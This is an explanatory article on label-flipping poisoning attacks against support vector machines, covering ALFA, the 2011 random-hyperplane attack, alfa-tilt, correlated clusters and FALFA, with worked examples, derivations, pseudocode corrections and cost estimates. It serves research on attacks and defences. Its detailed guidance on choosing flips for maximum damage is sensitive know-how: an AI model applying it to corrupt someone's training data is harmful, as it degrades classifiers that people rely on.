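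An RBF kernel does not protect an SVM from label flips. Earlier work in robust statistics had recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit how much a small change in the training data can affect the classifier. But Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that carefully chosen flips severely damaged RBF SVMs. They explained that bounding the feature space helps against an attacker who can move points anywhere, whereas a label-flipper cannot move points but can make a flexible boundary bend. The bound on the length of feature vectors weakens furthest-first flipping in particular, but the attacker can still choose other flips.

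Furthest-first also flips the examples whose true class is most obvious, so a human checker would spot those wrong labels first. The equal-cost assumption does not account for this.

### Entropy gives nearly the same ranking

An attacker could also rank examples by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and flip the labels of those with the highest or lowest values. Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next, commonly use entropy to find the examples a model is least sure about. The following derivation shows which labels such a rule would pick, but no measured error rates support it.

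An SVM outputs a score and not a probability, so the attacker first has to convert one into the other. A common method is to pass the score through a sigmoid:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), with t = a f(x) + c,

where a is a positive number and c a constant, both fitted to data. The entropy of the prediction, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Differentiating H with respect to t gives −t p(1 − p)/ln 2. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, H rises while t is negative, peaks at t = 0, where p is 50%, and falls from there on. It also has the same value at t and −t. Entropy therefore depends only on |t|, and always falls as |t| grows:

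| Size of t | Probability of the more likely class | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 |

If c is 0, t is a multiple of the score, so sorting from high to low entropy gives exactly the nearest-first order, and the reverse sort gives the furthest-first order. The sigmoid squeezes the numbers together but doesn't change their order.

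If c is not 0, the 50% level lies at f(x) = −c/a instead of on the SVM's boundary, so ranking points by entropy differs a little from ranking them by distance to the boundary. With a = 2 and c = 1, the 50% level is at a score of −0.5. A point with a score of −0.9 then has t = −0.8 and a point with a score of 0.4 has t = 1.8, so the first has higher entropy even though it is farther from the boundary. The constant c tends to matter most when one class is much larger than the other.

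An attacker who computes entropy from something other than the SVM's score can get a very different ranking. The attacker could use the labels of a point's nearest neighbours, so that a point with five positive and five negative neighbours has an entropy of 1 bit. This doesn't require training an SVM, but the high-entropy points are again where the classes mix, and flipping labels there has the same weakness as nearest-first. A spam researcher might instead compute the entropy of the words in an email, which is low for a message that repeats one phrase and higher for a varied one. There is no reason to expect this entropy to follow the distance to the boundary.

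The attacker could also train several models and rank emails by how much the models disagree, measured by the entropy of their votes. With ten models, the entropy is 1 bit for a 5 to 5 split, 0.47 bits for a 9 to 1 split, and 0 if they all agree. An email can lie close to the SVM's boundary even when decision trees and other classifiers all put it in the same class, so low entropy doesn't imply a large SVM margin. This ranking is arguably more useful for finding examples that are easy for every model than for predicting how a particular SVM behaves.

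### The retrained SVM is missing from the ranking

Each of these rankings is fixed before any label is flipped. It is based on the clean SVM, or on no SVM at all, but the victim trains a different SVM on the flipped labels. Xiao and colleagues gave the same explanation for why, with large budgets, furthest-first pushed the error past 50% on some datasets while ALFA tended to hold it at 50%.

Scoring points one at a time also doesn't account for how flips combine. Suppose a linear SVM has f(x) equal to the first of two features, C = 1, and the data are centred on (0, 0). The positive training points include (5, 10), (5, −10), (4, 10) and (4, 11), and the attacker can flip two labels. Furthest-first compares only the first feature, so it picks (5, 10) and (5, −10).

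If both flipped points reach the cap on α, together they add (−10, 0) to w, because their second features cancel. Flipping the other two points instead would add (−8, −21) at the cap, a vector more than twice as long. Most of that vector runs along the old boundary, so it can turn the boundary, whereas the first pair's vector can only oppose w. Whether the boundary does turn depends on how much of the vector is offset as α rises for the correctly labelled points, and an attacker can only find that out by working through the retraining.

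## How does ALFA make the choice of flips computable?

In ALFA, Xiao and colleagues account for retraining by replacing the bilevel problem with a single objective that the attacker and the learner can both minimise. The algorithm alternates between training an SVM on the current flips and choosing the flips again, and stops when the flips no longer change.

### One expression for both sides

A damaging set of flipped labels, they reasoned, should fit the clean SVM badly and the tainted SVM well. If labels with a large loss on the old boundary have almost none on the new one, the boundary has moved a long way, and the correct labels probably fit it badly. Write z for the candidate labels, f_y for the clean SVM, f_z for the SVM trained on z, and w_y and w_z for their weights. ALFA looks for the z with at most L flips that minimises

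[½‖w_z‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f_z(xᵢ))] − [½‖w_y‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f_y(xᵢ))].

Both brackets contain the SVM training objective on the flipped labels. The first gives its value for the retrained SVM, f_z, and the second its value for the old one, f_y. Retraining minimizes this objective, so the difference is never positive. ALFA looks for the flips for which retraining lowers the objective the most.

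In the four-point example, flipping the label at 2 raises the training objective to 3.5, and retraining lowers it to 2, a drop of 1.5. Flipping the label at 1 raises the objective to 2.5, and retraining lowers it to 1.5, a drop of 1. The more damaging flip has the larger drop. The drop also differs between the two outliers in the 101-point example: it is 0 with the outlier at 90, where retraining returns the same classifier, and 101.5 with the outlier at 200.

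The second bracket doesn't contain f_z, so for any fixed labels, the classifier that minimises the whole expression is the SVM that the victim would train. The two levels therefore no longer conflict, and the attacker can minimise over the labels and the classifier together in a single problem.

This simplification removes the errors on correctly labelled points from the expression, so a large saving is a sign of damage but doesn't measure it.

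### Two copies of every point

Xiao and colleagues next gave every training point two copies, one with its own label and one with the opposite label. An indicator qᵢ selects between them: 0 keeps the clean label of point i, and 1 flips it. Let mᵢ be the point's signed margin under a candidate classifier f, always measured with the clean label, and mᵢ⁰ its signed margin under the clean SVM. Without the constant ½‖w_y‖², which is the same for every choice of flips, the expression becomes

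½ wᵀw + C Σᵢ { (1 − qᵢ) [max(0, 1 − mᵢ) − max(0, 1 − mᵢ⁰)] + qᵢ [max(0, 1 + mᵢ) − max(0, 1 + mᵢ⁰)] }.

The attacker minimises this over the indicators and the classifier, subject to Σᵢ qᵢ ≤ L. The 2012 paper used a separate indicator for each copy and required the two to add up to 1. The form here, with one indicator per point, comes from the 2015 revision by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues.

Each qᵢ has to be 0 or 1, so this is an integer programme. Xiao and colleagues relaxed it by letting qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. A point with qᵢ = 0.3 then contributes 70% of the loss for its clean label and 30% of the loss for the opposite one, which equals its expected loss if its label is flipped with probability 0.3.

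The relaxed problem still contains products of unknowns, because each indicator qᵢ multiplies a loss that depends on f. But it becomes easy if either the indicators or f is fixed. With the indicators fixed, minimising over f is a quadratic programme, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the indicators are whole numbers, this is ordinary SVM training on the flipped labels. With f fixed, the losses are known, and minimising over the indicators is a linear programme. ALFA alternates between these two steps.

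### With equal costs, the linear programme is a sort

Collecting the terms that contain qᵢ shows what the linear programme does. Define

φ(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m),

which is the increase in a point's loss when its label flips and the boundary stays put. The part of the expression that depends on the indicators is then

C Σᵢ qᵢ [φ(mᵢ) − φ(mᵢ⁰)].

Setting qᵢ to 1 lowers the expression by C times the difference φ(mᵢ⁰) − φ(mᵢ), so this difference is the gain from flipping point i. If every flip uses the same amount of the budget, the best choice is to flip the L points with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain isn't positive. Sorting the points by gain finds them without a general linear-programming solver.

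The function φ(m) equals 2m when m is between −1 and 1, m + 1 when m is larger, and m − 1 when m is smaller. It increases with m, so a gain is positive exactly when the point's margin is lower under the tainted SVM than under the clean one. ALFA flips the labels of the points that the boundary has already moved against the most, which pushes the boundary further in the same direction.

When labels have unequal costs, the linear programme ranks points by gain per unit of cost and takes them in that order until the budget runs out. This may leave one point with a fractional indicator, and rounding can then waste budget. Suppose the budget is 3, one label has a gain of 4 and costs 1, and another has a gain of 9 and costs 3. The linear programme flips the first label completely and two thirds of the second. If the attacker can make only whole flips and takes the largest indicator first, they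 flip the first label and don't have enough budget left for the second, although flipping only the second would have gained 9.

With equal costs, the relaxed problem has the same lowest value as the problem restricted to whole flips, because for any f, some best choice of indicators consists only of zeros and ones. The relaxation therefore doesn't make the problem any easier to solve exactly. ALFA is fast because it alternates between the two easy problems and accepts the solution it reaches, which may not be the best one.

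### Where the search starts

Before the first round, ALFA sets the tainted SVM's losses to zero for both copies of every point. No real classifier has such losses, because a point's two losses always add up to at least 2. The gain from flipping point i is then φ(mᵢ⁰), and since φ increases with m, the first round flips the L points with the largest clean margins, which is furthest-first with the sign taken into account.

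ALFA starts from artificial losses because, with the real losses of the clean SVM, every mᵢ would equal mᵢ⁰ and every gain would be 0. No flip would then improve the linear programme's objective, and the search could stop immediately.

With equal costs, the whole procedure is:

1. Train the clean SVM and record every point's clean margin.
2. Flip the L labels with the largest positive clean margins.
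3. Train an SVM on the flipped labels and compute every point's new margin.
4. Compute all the gains, go back to the clean labels, and flip the L with the largest positive gains.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set of flips stays the same.

In step 3, an implementation has to compute the margins from the trained classifier rather than rely on the losses the solver returns. The quadratic programme gives no weight to the label that ALFA did not choose for a point, so the solver may return any sufficiently large number as that label's loss, but step 4 needs the true loss.

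The 2012 pseudocode also contains a slip in its last lines. It goes down the list of labels and keeps flipping while the sum of the indicators is no more than the budget L. If the indicators are L ones followed by zeros, the sum never exceeds L, so a program that followed this rule literally would flip every label in the training set. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, and the 2015 version flips the first L labels on the list. If fewer than L gains are positive, that version still uses the whole budget by flipping labels whose indicators are 0.

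### How the second round can improve on the first

In this small example, retraining changes which flip is chosen. There are eleven training points and an SVM without the constant b, with C = 0.005 and L = 1. Two points, (2, 0) and (4, −6), are positive. The other nine lie at (0, 1) with a positive label or at (0, −1) with a negative one. C is small enough to meet the condition Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved, so every dual coefficient α equals C whatever the labels are. The weights w are then C times the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label, and retraining after a flip takes only a subtraction.

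The table gives the signed margins in units of C, measured with the clean labels.

| Label flipped | Sum of label × point | Margin of (2, 0) | Margin of (4, −6) | Margin of each other point | Points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (6, 3) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 4 | −10 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, −6) | (−2, 15) | −4 | −98 | 15 | 2 |

ALFA starts by flipping (2, 0), which has the largest clean margin. All the margins are well inside the gap, where φ(m) = 2m, so each point's gain is proportional to how far its margin has fallen. After the first retraining, the margin of (2, 0) has fallen by 8 and that of (4, −6) by 16, so ALFA flips (4, −6) instead of (2, 0). After the next retraining, the margin of (4, −6) has still fallen the most, and the search stops. With this final flip, the SVM misclassifies two points instead of one, and no other single flip makes it misclassify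 more.

### Why the objective never rises, and where it can stop

Retraining finds the classifier with the lowest objective value for the current flips, and sorting finds the flips with the lowest objective value for the current classifier. As Xiao and colleagues pointed out, neither step can raise this value. This holds only from the first retraining onwards, because the starting losses do not come from a real classifier. There are finitely many sets of flips, and each has a single value after retraining, so the value must eventually stop falling.

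But it can stop at a set of flips that is not the best. Each step changes only the labels or only the classifier, while a better solution may require changing both at once. The four-point example with C = 1 and a budget of two flips shows this. The points at −2 and 2 have the largest clean margins, so ALFA flips those, and retraining gives f(x) = −x/2. The gains are then:

| Training point | Clean margin | φ of clean margin | Margin after retraining | φ of that margin | Gain |
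|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 5 |

The two outer points still have the largest gains, so the search stops. These flips raise the training objective to 6.5 on the old boundary, and retraining lowers it to 3.125, a reduction of 3.375. Flipping the labels at 1 and 2 would have given a larger reduction, from 5.5 to 0, because all four labels would then be negative and the constant score f(x) = −1 would fit them with no loss.

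ALFA therefore missed the best pair under its own surrogate objective, but on this tiny dataset that helped the attacker. The pair it chose gives an error of 100% on unseen inputs, against 50% for the other pair.

The example may also help explain why ALFA tended to hold the error at 50% in the 2012 experiments. When all the flips fall in one class, the learner can fit the tainted labels with low loss by using a lopsided classifier, and ALFA's objective favors flips that can be fitted this way.

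### When the objective favours the weaker attack

A surrogate objective can also mislead an attacker who minimises it perfectly. Suppose the attacker may flip one label among five training points that also serve as the test set: (2, 3) positive, (−2, −3) negative, (1, −2) positive, (−1, 2) negative, and (1, −2) positive again. The SVM has no constant b, and C = 0.025.

The condition for every α to equal C holds here too. The largest sum of absolute similarities is 13 + 13 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 38, for the points (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and 0.025 × 38 = 0.95, which is below 1. Multiplying each point by its label gives (2, 3) twice and (1, −2) three times, so there are only two kinds of flip. The clean sum is (7, 0), and the clean SVM classifies all five points correctly.

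| Label flipped | Sum of label × point | Margin of (2, 3) and (−2, −3) | Margin of the other three | Errors | ALFA's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (7, 0) | 14C | 7C | 0 of 5 | 24.5C² |
| (2, 3) or (−2, −3) | (3, −6) | −12C | 15C | 2 of 5 | −1.5C² |
| one of the other three | (5, 4) | 22C | −3C | 3 of 5 | 14.5C² |

Flipping one of the three points at (1, −2) and (−1, 2) would do the most damage, but ALFA never tries it. ALFA starts by flipping (2, 3) or (−2, −3), because these points have the largest clean margins. Retraining lowers the margins of these two points by 26C and raises those of the other three by 8C, so ALFA keeps its choice. A more thorough search would not have helped, because this choice already gives the objective its lowest possible value with one flip, −1.5C².

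If ALFA had started by flipping (1, −2), it would also have stayed there. The margins of the three points would have fallen by 10C, and those of the other two would have risen. The search therefore stays at either kind of flip if it starts there, so the starting rule determines which one ALFA returns.

When every α equals C, all the training points' margins lie between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is linear, and the saving simplifies to ½‖w_z − w_y‖². ALFA then looks for the flips that move the weights as far as possible. A single flip moves them by 2C times the length of the point's feature vector, so the objective ranks (2, 3), whose squared length is 13, above (1, −2), whose squared length is 5. The number of other points near the boundary doesn't matter. Under an RBF kernel every feature vector has length 1, so with such a small C all single flips would have the same value.

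ALFA's shortcuts are only part of the problem in this example. The 2012 bilevel problem asks the attacker to maximise the total hinge loss on the correct labels, which is 4.475 after flipping (2, 3) and 4.125 after flipping (1, −2). An attacker who solved that problem exactly would therefore also pick the weaker flip, (2, 3), because two badly misclassified points add more loss than three that are only just on the wrong side. The problem starts with maximising a loss instead of the number of errors. These five points were chosen to produce this result, so they don't show how often it happens on real data.

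### What the search costs

ALFA usually converged after 5 to 10 rounds in the 2012 experiments. Xiao and colleagues' MATLAB program, which they had not specially optimised, took about 3 seconds to choose flips from 300 training points. Each round trains one SVM and sorts one list, and the attack needs one more training for the clean SVM. The number of flips hardly affects the running time, because every round chooses all L of them together.

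Measuring the damage directly takes much more computation. The attack of Paudice and colleagues tries every remaining label in turn, retrains the classifier with that label flipped as well, and keeps the flip that causes the highest error on a separate validation set, rather than using a surrogate objective. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Choosing 20 flips from 300 points this way takes 300 + 299 + … + 281 = 5,810 trainings. On the five-point example, this attack would find the flip that causes three errors, because it counts errors. With a larger budget, it can still miss the best set of flips, as in the hub example.

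### Later versions of the objective

Xiao and colleagues stated their framework for any classifier that minimises a loss plus a penalty on its size, and treated the SVM as a special case. Changing the loss changes φ and therefore the sorting rule. *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) makes such a change in an attack called FALFA, which targets classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks.

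FALFA also looks for labels that fit the tainted model well and the clean model badly, but it drops the size penalty and compares only the losses. Cross-entropy makes the choice of labels particularly simple. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the positive class, and let t = log(p / (1 − p)). If the signed margin m is t for a positive point and −t for a negative one, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Flipping the label changes it by

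log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m.

So φ(m) is m, and the gain from a flip is the clean margin minus the tainted margin. Chang and colleagues use a linear-programming solver, but their budget counts every flip equally, so sorting the flips by gain would again give the same answer.

The two attacks also start differently. FALFA begins with random flips, as many as the budget allows, and trains its first tainted model on those. These flips always satisfy the budget, and Chang and colleagues say this guarantees that the linear programme has a solution at any budget. The result also depends on chance, because a different random start may lead the search to stop at a different set of flips.

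The argument that the objective never rises does not carry over to neural networks. It requires retraining to minimize the objective for the current labels, which SVM training does but neural network training generally doesn't. Anyone implementing FALFA should also check the signs in the printed pseudocode, which are the reverse of those in the text. The text correctly counts flips by multiplying each label change by +1 for points of class 0 and by −1 for points of class 1. With the pseudocode's signs, every flip would count as negative, and the budget would never limit anything.

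Chang and colleagues give two reasons for FALFA's speed. It has one variable per label where the 2012 form of ALFA has two, and since they put the solving time at roughly the 2.5th power of the number of variables, each round should be about 5.6 times faster. FALFA also settled after 2 rounds on average, while their runs of ALFA needed more than 5. Together these would make it at least 14 times faster. The measured advantage varied widely:

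| Dataset | Training points | FALFA | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMC | 1,178 | 22.4 seconds | 405.8 seconds |
| Breastcancer | 455 | 5.3 seconds | 7.4 seconds |

FALFA was about 18 times faster than ALFA on CMC but only 1.4 times faster on Breastcancer. ALFA's timings on CMC had a standard deviation of 348.4 seconds. Some of the difference in speed must come from the models, since FALFA attacked a neural network and ALFA an SVM with an RBF kernel. FALFA's halving of the number of variables gives it no advantage over the 2015 form of ALFA, which already has one indicator per label. The two attacks did similar damage overall.

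The objective rewards flipped labels that the tainted model fits well, so the model's accuracy on its own training data can stay high while its accuracy on new data falls. In the same experiments, random flips lowered both at a similar rate. On Yeast, the hardest of the ten datasets, average test accuracy was only 65.8% with clean labels. Adding more chosen flips there had a limited effect on test accuracy but raised training accuracy, so a victim who looked only at training accuracy would conclude that the problem had become easier. Chang and colleagues think that once test accuracy is close to chance, the attack can no longer increase the loss on new data, so it reduces the loss on the tainted training data instead.

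Researchers still test defences against ALFA. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) used it to flip 5%, 10% and 25% of the labels in Moon, an artificial dataset. The paper describes ALFA as altering the labels to maximise the original classifier's loss on the tainted data. This covers only the half of the objective that decides the first round. An attacker who followed only that description would flip the points with the largest clean margins and never retrain.

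## How do attacks that tilt the boundary or grow sets of flips work?

ALFA follows a single path from one starting point and returns the set of flips it reaches. Other attacks generate many sets of flips by partly random rules, train an SVM on each, and keep the set that scores best. The 2011 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov and its successor, alfa-tilt, build each set from scratch. The correlated clusters attack grows its sets one flip at a time.

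### The 2011 attack

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced their attack in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues set it out again in 2015. The attacker trains one SVM on the clean labels, then repeats these steps N times:

1. Draw a random hyperplane in feature space. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.
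2. Give every training point a number vᵢ, which depends on the clean SVM and on the random hyperplane.
3. Flip the labels of the L points with the lowest vᵢ.
4. Train an SVM on the flipped labels and measure its test error.

At the end, the attacker keeps the set of flips that gave the highest test error. The number that decides the flips is

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ.

The term αᵢ/C is 0 for reserve vectors, 1 for error vectors, and between 0 and 1 for margin vectors. The term sᵢ is the point's signed margin under the clean SVM (its label times its score), divided by the largest margin in the training set. The term qᵢ is the same quantity for the random hyperplane, and is unrelated to the indicators qᵢ in ALFA. The constants β₁ and β₂ weight the last two terms. The 2011 paper set both to 0.1, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the advice because these values had given reasonable results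 on several datasets.

With weights this small, the first term mostly determines the order of the vᵢ values. An error vector has vᵢ of at least 0.8, because the other two terms can subtract at most 0.1 each. A reserve vector has vᵢ below 0.1, unless the random hyperplane puts it unusually far on the wrong side. So the attacker flips reserve vectors first, and the sᵢ and qᵢ terms mostly determine which ones. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues explain that a reserve vector is more likely to become a margin or error vector after the flip, which draws the new boundary closer to it and changes the SVM a lot.

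If β₂ were 0, every repetition would give the same set. With at least L reserve vectors, that set would consist of the L points with the largest clean margins, which is also ALFA's starting set. The 2011 attack is therefore a randomized form of furthest-first flipping, and the randomness has to make up for the weaknesses of that rule.

### What the random hyperplane adds

Furthest-first can pick flips whose effects cancel out. The random hyperplane reduces this problem because it favours points that shift the weights in a common direction.

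A flipped point adds its feature vector to w, multiplied by its α and its new label. Suppose qᵢ is positive, so the point lies on the side of the random hyperplane that matches its clean label. Flipping a positive point then subtracts a vector that points towards the hyperplane's positive side, and flipping a negative point adds a vector that points towards its negative side. Both push w away from the random hyperplane's weights, so flips in the two classes reinforce each other's effect on w.

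In the earlier two-feature example, the clean score equalled the first feature, and furthest-first flipped the labels of (5, 10) and (5, −10). Suppose the random hyperplane gives each point a score equal to its second feature, and all other training points lie closer to the centre in both features.

| Positive training point | sᵢ | qᵢ | vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 1 | 0.91 | −0.191 |
| (4, 11) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.180 |
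| (4, 10) | 0.8 | 0.91 | −0.171 |
| (5, −10) | 1 | −0.91 | −0.009 |

The attacker now flips (5, 10) and (4, 11). If both reach the cap on α, they add (−9, −21) to w, which can rotate the boundary. A different hyperplane would give a different pair. The attacker cannot tell in advance which direction the correctly labelled points will counteract least, so he tries many hyperplanes.

Under an RBF kernel, the random hyperplane is also useful because it tends to produce clusters of flips. Its score varies smoothly with the input, so neighbouring points of the same class get similar values of qᵢ. Furthest-first is not designed to produce such clusters.

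### Drawing the hyperplane

To generate a random hyperplane in the feature space of an RBF kernel, the attacker draws n + 1 random numbers from a uniform distribution, where n is the number of training points. These numbers serve as a dual coefficient for each point and a constant b, which he puts into the usual formula for an SVM's score without any training. He cannot draw the hyperplane's weights one by one because there are infinitely many.

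The 2015 pseudocode does not give the range of these numbers. Drawing them from a range symmetric around zero, such as −1 to 1, keeps the N candidate sets from being almost identical. A programmer might instead draw from 0 to C, the range of real dual coefficients. Each point would then contribute with the sign of its own label, so the random hyperplane's normal vector would always point roughly from the centre of the negative class to the centre of the positive class. For 200 points in two classes centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, the direction of this vector would differ by only a few degrees between draws.

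Dividing by the largest value also goes wrong if the random hyperplane puts every training point on the wrong side. The largest qᵢ is then negative, and dividing by it reverses the order of the points. Dividing by the largest absolute value is safer.

The attacker also has to choose N, for which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give no value. Because the draws are independent, the chance that none of N draws is among the best 5% of the sets this method can produce is 0.95 to the power N. That is 60% for 10 draws and just under 5% for 59, so a few dozen repetitions are probably enough to find a good candidate. But the best 5% of these sets may be far from the best set overall, since the method only tries sets that consist mostly of confidently classified points.

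### alfa-tilt picks the set by angle

For alfa-tilt, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues kept this way of generating candidates and changed how the attacker picks the winner. He no longer measures test error. He measures how far the boundary has rotated in feature space, using the angle θ between the weights w_y of the clean SVM and the weights w_z of the SVM trained on the flipped labels:

cos θ = (w_z · w_y) / (‖w_z‖ ‖w_y‖).

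With a kernel, the attacker never needs the weights themselves. If α′ stands for the tainted SVM's dual coefficients, the numerator is

w_z · w_y = Σᵢ Σⱼ α′ᵢ zᵢ αⱼ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the two lengths follow from similar sums.

"Tilt" here means only this rotation of the hyperplane. It doesn't refer to tilting a loss function, which means reweighting the training examples so that the hardest or easiest ones count more. In alfa-tilt, the victim trains an ordinary SVM with the standard hinge loss.

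The 2015 paper's formula for the criterion is backwards. It selects the labels that maximise cos θ, as does the last step of the pseudocode. The cosine is largest when the angle is 0, so a program that followed the formula would keep the candidate that moved the boundary least. The paper's text says the aim is to force the hyperplane "to rotate as much as possible", and *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) also describes alfa-tilt as maximising the angle. An implementation should therefore minimise the cosine.

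### Why an angle might stand in for error

The idea comes from Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011), *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*. They related an SVM's robustness against label flips to this angle, assuming that the data are spread uniformly in feature space. They called this assumption "agnostic" because it uses no knowledge of where the data lie.

Suppose the data are spread evenly in every direction around some point, and both boundaries pass through that point at an angle of θ degrees to each other. The two SVMs then disagree only about inputs in two opposite wedges, each θ degrees wide, which together hold 2θ/360 of the inputs. A rotation of 45° therefore changes a quarter of the predictions, and one of 90° changes half. If the clean SVM made few mistakes, nearly all of those changes are new errors.

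Unlike test error, the angle requires no clean data beyond the training set, and it lets the attacker distinguish between candidates that cause the same number of errors. It also avoids a selection bias in experiments. If a researcher picks the set of flips with the highest error on a test set and then reports that same error, the figure is a little too high, because the choice favours sets that happened to cause more errors on those particular inputs.

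But the assumption is strong. Real data come in clusters, so a wedge may contain many points or none. In the five-point example, the flip that rotates the boundary by about 63° causes two errors, while the one that rotates it by about 39° causes three. Under an RBF kernel the assumption cannot hold exactly, because the inputs occupy only a thin curved surface in an infinite-dimensional feature space.

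The angle also ignores the constant b, so alfa-tilt doesn't account for sliding the boundary without rotating it, which can do a lot of damage. In the four-point example, flipping the label at 1 only slides the boundary, so the angle is 0. Flipping the label at 2 makes w_z equal to 0, which leaves the angle undefined, so a program would have to handle this case separately. In practice, b probably changes little when flips are balanced between the classes, but an attacker who flips labels mostly in one class is likely to move it.

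Attacks that never compute an angle can also rotate the boundary substantially. In 2012, Xiao and colleagues noticed that ALFA had turned the boundary of a linear SVM by almost 90° on artificial data with a curved class border.

Researchers still test training methods against alfa-tilt. Slides from 2025 for *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* report the accuracy of several methods on the artificial Moon dataset with labels flipped by alfa-tilt.

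### Correlated clusters grows sets one flip at a time

Correlated clusters, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues introduced in the same 2015 paper as alfa-tilt, builds on the candidates that work, whereas alfa-tilt discards a bad candidate and starts the next one from scratch. A "cluster" here is a set of flips, not a group of nearby points. The flips in it are "correlated" if they do more damage together, though the researchers say they use the word loosely.

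The attacker judges a set by training an SVM on the flipped labels and counting how many training points it misclassifies according to their clean labels. The procedure is:

1. Train the clean SVM and record its error on the training set.
2. Make M sets, each with a single randomly chosen flip, and train an SVM on each one to see how much the error rises.
3. For each set, pick some random mutations. A mutation changes one label, either by flipping a clean one or by restoring one that the set had flipped. Each of the n possible mutations has a probability of L/n of being picked, so there are L per set on average. Train an SVM for each and record its error.
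4. Among all the recorded mutations of all the sets, carry out the one with the highest error. This gives a new set, and the set it came from stays in the pool.
5. If the new set has more than L flips, find the flip whose reversal leaves the highest error, and reverse it.
6. Pick and evaluate random mutations for the new set, as in step 3. Then delete the worst set, so that M remain.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 N times, and return the best set found at any point.

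In the prose, the attacker prunes the pool "periodically", but in the pseudocode he deletes one set every round. N has to be at least L, because a set that starts with one flip and gains at most one per round needs L − 1 rounds to use the whole budget. Even then, a set may not reach L flips, since the attacker may spend rounds on several different sets. The best set may also have fewer than L flips if adding more did not help.

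Correlated clusters deals with interactions between flips more directly than the other methods do. To test a new flip, the attacker retrains with it and the existing flips in place to see whether it helps, does nothing or undoes earlier damage. The attack of Paudice and colleagues does this too, but correlated clusters tries only a random sample of labels at each step and builds several sets of flips at once.

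In the hub example, repeatedly taking the most damaging flip gave five errors out of a possible six, and keeping several sets can do better. Flipping the hub and one inner node causes four errors, and so does flipping two inner nodes. An attacker who keeps both pairs can add a third inner node to the second pair and reach six. This takes some luck, because the second pair has to survive the pruning and the sample has to include the right mutation.

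### The problem with counting errors on the training set

The attacker in the hub example succeeds only if he counts errors on the test points. In the published method, he counts errors on the training points, using their clean labels. Each flip makes the SVM misclassify exactly one training point, the flipped one, so every set of three flips gives three errors and he has no reason to prefer the three inner nodes.

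This can happen with real data too, especially with a flexible kernel. Suppose an RBF SVM has 200 training points and the attacker flips 20 labels. If the SVM bends its boundary just enough to fit each wrong label and changes no other predictions, its training error, measured against the original labels, rises by 10 percentage points. But the error on unseen inputs may hardly change, because few of them fall in the small pockets around the flipped points, so the attacker would overrate this set of flips.

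It is hard to say how often this misleads the search. Flips that move the boundary far enough to misclassify many unflipped points still get a higher count than flips that only produce pockets, so the count does reflect real damage. An attacker with spare clean data could avoid the problem by counting errors on that data instead, but would then have fewer points to train on or need to collect more.

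### How many SVMs each attack trains

Training SVMs takes most of the computing time in all of these attacks. The 2011 attack and alfa-tilt train one SVM on the clean labels and one for each of the N candidate sets, so they train N + 1 in total regardless of the number of flips.

Correlated clusters trains far more. The start takes one training for the clean SVM, M for the single flips and about ML for their mutations. Each of the N rounds then takes one training for the new set and about L for its mutations. The total is about

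1 + (M + N)(L + 1),

and a round in which the attacker has to reverse a flip adds up to L + 1 more, because he tries reversing each flip in the set.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give no values for M or N, so the figures below use M = 10 and N = 100 as an illustration, with 20 flips among 200 training points. The last row is for an attacker using Paudice and colleagues' method on the same data.

| Attack | SVMs trained |
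|---|---|
| ALFA, at 5 to 10 rounds | 6 to 11 |
| 2011 attack or alfa-tilt | 101 |
| Correlated clusters | about 2,300, plus up to 1,700 for reversals |
| Trying every remaining flip at each step | 3,810 |

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues report no timings, but they say that correlated clusters needed "significantly increased computational time" and that ALFA and alfa-tilt were much more efficient. The estimates are consistent with this.

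The difference hardly matters to an attacker when the training set is this small, because if training one SVM takes 10 milliseconds, even 4,000 take 40 seconds. The gap widens quickly as the data grow. Suppose there are 2,000 training points and 200 flips, the same share as before. N must now be at least 200, so correlated clusters with M = 10 trains about 42,000 SVMs. Each SVM also takes longer to train, because kernel SVM training time usually grows somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of points. At 1 to 10 seconds each, correlated clusters would take between half a day and five days, while alfa-tilt with N = 100 would finish in 2 to 17 minutes.

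Extra machines speed up alfa-tilt more than they speed up correlated clusters. Alfa-tilt's candidate sets don't depend on one another, so 100 processors could train SVMs on all 100 at once. In correlated clusters, the attacker can evaluate the mutations of one set in parallel, but each round depends on the result of the previous one.

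## How can gradients choose flips that are all-or-nothing?

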